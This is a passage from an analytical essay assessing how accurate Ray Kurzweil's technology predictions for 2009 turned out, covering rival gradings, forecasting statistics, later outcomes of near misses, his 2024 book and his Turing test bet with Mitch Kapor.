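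The essayist found 4 correct out of the 59 predictions he could rate, or 7 percent. Counting three debatable ones would make it 7 out of 62, or 11 percent. His list draws on several of Kurzweil's books and differs from the set Kurzweil graded. Most of the dated entries are for 2019, a year whose predictions Armstrong's volunteers also graded harshly. The essayist's rules were strict too. He counted near misses as wrong, failed any prediction containing "and" if any part of it failed, and left out predictions too vague to settle. His 7 percent and Kurzweil's 86 percent therefore measure different predictions by different standards, so it makes no sense to average them or treat one as a correction of the other.

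Some of his grades are harsher than his own rules require. One entry for 2009 reads "Cables are disappearing" and goes on to describe computer accessories communicating wirelessly. He marked it false because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. But the sentence describes a process under way. Armstrong, whose sample of ten included the fuller version of this prediction, rated it weakly true.

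Another prediction was that people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses. He rejected the literal reading because pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999, so a few users in 2009 proved nothing. That is a good reason to give Kurzweil no credit for foresight, but not to call the statement false. He also didn't apply it consistently, since he gave a "yes" to the widespread use of cochlear implants in 2019 while remarking that this was arguably true when Kurzweil predicted it.

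He also left out the prediction about the speed of a $1,000 computer because he considered peak speed a poor measure, which removed one of Kurzweil's clearest near-hits. But his low grade for translating telephones looks fair, because the list dates them to the "early 2000s", years before the apps Kurzweil cited in his defence. Grading entries like the first two more leniently would raise the score by several points, but it would still be far below 86.

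### Whether half right is good

Armstrong wrote in *Assessing Kurzweil* that even 30 percent is far better than chance, and this is the main point in favor of Kurzweil's record. A detailed prediction can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. When several readers asked what the chance rate was, Armstrong conceded that he had only a subjective impression, since the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to yield a base rate. As one of those readers replied, chance is the wrong comparison. Anyone with ordinary knowledge of the world will do better than a random generator of sentences about the future, so Kurzweil should be compared with other informed people.

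Forecasters often express such a comparison as a skill score, the share of the possible improvement over a baseline that somebody achieves:

skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If an informed reader of technology magazines in 1999 would have got 15 percent of the same statements right, Kurzweil's 43 percent gives him a skill of 0.33, which would be a real achievement. If that reader would have got 40 percent right, Kurzweil's skill is 0.05. Both baselines are invented, because none of these gradings compares Kurzweil with another forecaster on the same questions.

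Some of the statements were surely easy. One volunteer described marking a statement false because it claimed that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel, then marking the next one true, "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." Under Armstrong's rules the pair scored one out of two. The volunteer thought the second statement trivial but admitted that hindsight might be misleading him, which is a reasonable worry. In the same discussion, two readers argued over whether China's growth after 1999 had been obvious in advance. One pointed out that China was already the world's seventh-largest economy and growing fast. The other replied that people had been just as sure about Japan before its growth stalled.

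The predictions are also not independent. Another reader described an extreme case, a forecaster who makes a thousand predictions about computer speed in consecutive minutes, nearly all of which will come true or fail together. Such dependence makes a score much weaker evidence of ability, though it doesn't by itself raise or lower the score. If *n* predictions have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, Kurzweil's 147 predictions would be equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and the standard error on a score of 86 percent would rise from about 3 points to 8.

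Dependence between claims distorts the score if the grader divides up successes more finely than failures. Suppose there are ten groups of four claims, the claims in each group are all right or all wrong depending on the first, and five groups are right. A grader who counts every claim in the successful groups but counts each failed group as one mistake gets 20 right and 5 wrong, or 80 percent, even though half the groups failed. A commenter suspected that Kurzweil might have done something like this. Nobody has shown that he did, but matching his 147 entries against Armstrong's 172 would be a way to find out.

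A fair baseline is hard to build so long afterwards, because anyone who tries to forecast 2009 from what people knew in 1999 already knows what happened. One reader of Armstrong's results had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school, when it came out, and remembered noting in the margins which predictions he agreed with. He offered to look for his copy, which he thought might provide a small part of a baseline. The notes would at least show how many of the successful predictions one teenager found plausible at the time, though agreeing with a prediction is much easier than thinking of it.

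## How the near misses turned out, and how Kurzweil describes his record now

When Kurzweil graded a prediction "correct", he was describing the world at the end of 2009, so later events cannot change whether he was right. He graded 12 others "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or a couple of years, which made each of those grades a new forecast, due around the end of 2011. If the forecast came true on time, he had applied his own definition properly, though the original prediction was still late. If it didn't, the grade was wrong as well.

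The table gives two dates for each of five of these predictions and the three that Kurzweil marked wrong. The first date is based on a generous reading of the prediction, and the second on meeting everything he wrote.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's grade | Generous reading | Full wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer at 20 petaflops | Essentially correct | June 2012 | June 2013 |
| Students typically own a tablet under a pound | Essentially correct | November 2011 | Not yet |
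| Translating telephones in common use | Essentially correct | December 2014 | 2024 at the earliest |
| Many flying weapons the size of small birds | Essentially correct | About 2012 | Not yet |
| Over a hundred computers in the average household | Essentially correct | No clear date | No clear date |
| Trillion-dollar company in the named region | Wrong | September 2018 | September 2018 |
| Cars that drive themselves on highways | Wrong | 2017 | Not yet |
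| Most text created by speaking | Wrong | Not yet | Not yet |

### The predictions he called essentially correct

The supercomputer prediction came closest. IBM's Sequoia topped the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest machines in June 2012, with a theoretical peak of 20.1 petaflops and 16.3 on the ranking's benchmark. China's Tianhe-2 became the first machine to exceed 20 on the benchmark a year later. Kurzweil was therefore two and a half or three and a half years late, depending on the measure, and supercomputer speeds had grown more than tenfold in the meantime. His forecast was good by most standards, although the delay was longer than he had allowed for.

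Light tablets also arrived quickly. In 2010 Kurzweil wrote that weight was the main part of the prediction still to come. Amazon's Kindle Fire, which weighed just under a pound, went on sale in November 2011, and Apple's iPad mini, at about two-thirds of a pound, followed a year later. Kurzweil had also predicted that students of all ages would typically own such a device, but that did not happen. The computer most teenagers own is a phone, and American schools mostly bought Chromebooks, cheap laptops that weigh two or three pounds and have keyboards.

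Translation technology has also advanced faster than people have adopted it. Skype began testing spoken translation of calls in December 2014, at first between English and Spanish. Samsung built translation into ordinary phone calls in January 2024, including between English and Japanese, Kurzweil's example. Translation is now a routine feature of some phones, but most people still seldom make a translated call, so "commonly used" remains doubtful 17 years after the deadline.

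Kurzweil's evidence for tiny flying weapons was weak from the start. The Raven, which he cited as already deployed by the American military, has a wingspan of four and a half feet, about the same as a large hawk's. The Aeryon Scout, also in use, was built for surveillance. His better examples were still in development, including a flapping aircraft weighing less than 20 grams, which its maker demonstrated in 2011 but which never went into service. By 2012 or 2013, British soldiers in Afghanistan were using a helicopter about four inches long, but it carried cameras and no weapon. Kurzweil was right about the trend towards small, cheap and numerous aircraft, but he expected them to be smaller than they turned out to be. Small armed drones became common in the war in Ukraine after 2022, and most of them are much bigger than a small bird.

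The household prediction has no clear date because the count depends on what qualifies as a computer. Deloitte's surveys in the early 2020s found between 20 and 25 connected devices in the average American home. But one device can contain several processors, and many appliances have a processor but no connection, so the true number of computers could be well above or below a hundred.

A similar problem affects the prediction that people would typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. Kurzweil expected it to come true within a couple of years, partly because chips were being divided into two, four or eight cores. He counted each core as a computer, which few readers in 1999 would have done. By his method, an eight-core phone and a four-core laptop make a dozen computers, and many people had both by the mid-2010s.

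Some of the remaining predictions did better. The use of printing and writing paper fell steadily in rich countries after 2010, as he expected. He also wrote that most purchases of books, music, videos and games no longer involved a physical object in 2010. This became true of music in the United States in 2011, within the margin he allowed, and of home video in about 2016. Printed books still far outsell electronic ones.

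Two predictions about war look worse now than they did in 2010. Kurzweil had predicted that the US Department of Defense would focus primarily on the security of computing and communication. In 2023 the department requested about $13.5 billion for cyberspace activities, less than 2 percent of its budget. He had also predicted that humans would generally be far removed from the scene of battle, and cited low casualties among American tank crews as support. Since 2022, hundreds of thousands of soldiers have fought in trenches and ruined towns in Ukraine.

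None of the five predictions in the table was clearly true by the end of 2011. If Kurzweil had graded those five "partially correct", his total would have been 122 of 147, or 83 percent. The effect on his score is small because only 12 predictions had received the same grade as these five. But he was poor at judging how late his late predictions were, even when the products already existed. He tended to assume that general use would follow a product's launch within a year or two. For translation and student tablets, it took much longer or never came.

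### The predictions he called wrong

The prediction about a trillion-dollar company, the only one Kurzweil called "just wrong" in January 2010, has since come true more completely than the other two.

Apple was the first American company to reach a trillion dollars in market value, in August 2018, but its headquarters in Cupertino are south of the latitude of the Mason-Dixon Line. Amazon, in Seattle, briefly passed the mark that September and so was the first company to satisfy the prediction's wording. Microsoft, the company Kurzweil had in mind, reached a trillion dollars in April 2019, a little over nine years late.

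Kurzweil expected self-driving on highways to take about ten more years. In 2017 General Motors began selling a car that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, though they had to keep watching the road. In 2022 Mercedes-Benz introduced a system in Germany that let drivers look away, but only in slow motorway traffic. In November 2025 Waymo began offering the public freeway trips in its driverless taxis in three American metropolitan areas, and passengers there can sit back and relax, as Kurzweil promised.

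Kurzweil predicted the experience of using a self-driving car fairly well, but he predicted the engineering badly. He expected intelligent roads with control sensors that a car's guidance system would lock onto, whereas today's self-driving cars carry their own sensors and use ordinary roads. He also expected automation to come first to long journeys, while local roads stayed conventional, but Waymo started with local driving.

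Kurzweil's prediction about dictation is the clearest failure. He thought it might still come true within ten years, but that period ended in 2020. Speech recognition is now excellent and free on every phone, yet most people still type most of what they write. Kurzweil was describing how people write, and his readers would have understood him that way, so the enormous volume of automatic transcripts from meetings and videos doesn't make the prediction correct.

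### What he says in *The Singularity Is Nearer*

The 2024 book has no new grading of individual predictions. Its eight chapters cover subjects such as intelligence, jobs, health and danger, and the appendix documents the data on computing costs. In the opening pages, Kurzweil mentions critics who thought his timeline was too optimistic, but he doesn't mention any of his own misses.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil defends his record by pointing to trends. He lists what AI has done since his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*: it has mastered *Jeopardy!* and the board game Go, driven cars, passed bar exams and diagnosed cancer. He adds that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent. He concludes, "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity."

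The computing figure is impressive, and it is much easier to check than most of the 2009 predictions. Kurzweil doesn't compare it there with the rate from his 2010 review, which was about one doubling a year for computers and digital electronics. He called that rate "universally true across every category of information product". Growth by a factor of 11,200 over roughly 18 years is about 13.4 doublings, or one every 16 months. Eighteen annual doublings would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 262,000, about 23 times the increase he reports.

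So the trend he cares about most has continued, but more slowly than he predicted. This comparison uses only two points, and choosing different machines could change the doubling time by a month or two, but that could hardly account for a 23-fold shortfall. The slower rate also counts against his older claim that growth in computing is "doubly exponential", meaning that the doubling time gets shorter.

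His publisher claims more vaguely on the jacket that "dozens of his long-range predictions" have come true. This is surely right, but almost any of the existing gradings would support it. Even at the 43 percent that Armstrong's volunteers gave him, about 74 of the 172 statements for 2009 would count as true.

Kurzweil's other main argument is that expert opinion has moved towards him. Since 1999 he has predicted human-level AI by 2029. He told the Guardian in June 2024 that people in 1999 had thought it would take a century or more. In the book he notes that users of Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast future events, had brought their estimate forward to his date and at one point to 2026, which he joked put him among the people with slow timelines.

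In his 2010 review, Kurzweil describes a poll at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College in which AI experts estimated when a computer would pass the Turing test. By his account, the most popular answers were 25 years and 50 years. The first gives 2031, two years after his own date of 2029. Other published results from the same conference are less favourable to early dates. In those, 18 percent of attendees expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence by 2056, 41 percent expected it later and 41 percent never. Simulating all of human intelligence is harder than passing the Turing test, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, Kurzweil's date was much earlier than most experts expected, though some gave similar estimates.

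This is better evidence of foresight than anything in the 2009 review, because it includes what other informed people thought at the time. But it still only compares forecasts, and the forecasters who now agree with Kurzweil could be wrong too.

In the same Guardian interview, he said that for a few years after 2029, AI might not yet surpass the best humans at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. The allowance is reasonable, since AI may not master every skill in the same year. It would also make it easy to describe a partial miss as a success, much as his label "essentially correct" did.

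Other people have repeated the 86 percent figure. Dan Luu, who wrote the essay with the 7 percent score, traced one repetition to an article headlined "A Google Exec Just Claimed The Singularity Will Happen by 2029". The article praised Kurzweil's accuracy, but its headline misstated his forecast, which puts the singularity in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) is more careful, describing the figure as Kurzweil's own and adding that some independent estimates are much lower. It also credits him with predicting that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, though he gives the date as 1998. The prediction was right by either date, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

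### The bet with Mitch Kapor

The outcome of Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor will be harder to dispute. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) agreed on the statement "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor is betting that it is true. The $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

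Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the procedure. Three human judges each interview four candidates by text: one computer and three people. Each interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours in all. The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

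If a computer does both before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins.

With so few judges, a machine could pass by luck. If it has a chance *p* of fooling each judge independently, it passes the first test with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so a machine with a 30 percent chance of fooling each judge would pass about one time in five. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, because the machine must also seem about as human as real people do.

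Recent experiments have been much easier for the machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and a machine for five minutes, then identify the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a particular human persona, and 36 percent of the time without that instruction. With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed a short test, but a judge with two hours can return to earlier answers, look for contradictions and try many more kinds of question.

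Parts of Kapor's 2002 argument have held up better than others. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college admission test or winning *Jeopardy!*, because he thought these depended on recalling facts. He doubted that a machine could match human imagination, or understand human experience without having lived it. The *Jeopardy!* victory that Kurzweil now cites is therefore consistent with Kapor's position, but language models that write fiction and talk convincingly about grief are much harder to reconcile with it.

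The bet is still open in December 2026, with three years to run. Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on Metaculus who would win, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance. For a related question, about a long Turing test with well-informed and adversarial judges, their central estimate was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. A modest delay beyond that central estimate would lose Kurzweil the bet.

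The test is also difficult to arrange, because AI companies generally train their assistants to admit that they are machines, and a system that answers every question instantly and expertly is easy to recognise as one. Somebody has to prepare a machine to imitate a person's ignorance, mistakes and slow typing for two hours at a time, and then run the test.

A win would be strong evidence for Kurzweil's way of forecasting, because he named the date 30 years ahead, a capable opponent took the other side, and they agreed on the test long before anyone could know the result. A win would particularly support his belief that steady growth in computing would make human-level conversation possible in about that time.

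It would lend less support to his account of how this would happen. In 2010 he expected engineers to learn how the brain works by reverse-engineering it, with a full simulation around 2029. He cited a Swiss project that aimed to simulate the whole human neocortex by 2018. That project did not succeed, and today's language models learned mainly from text. As with self-driving cars, the result may come from a method he didn't describe.

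Even if Kurzweil wins and a machine passes for human in 2029, that wouldn't improve any of the grades for 2009 either. Those depend on what people owned and used that year, including whether translating telephones were in common use, and on whether Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions fairly.
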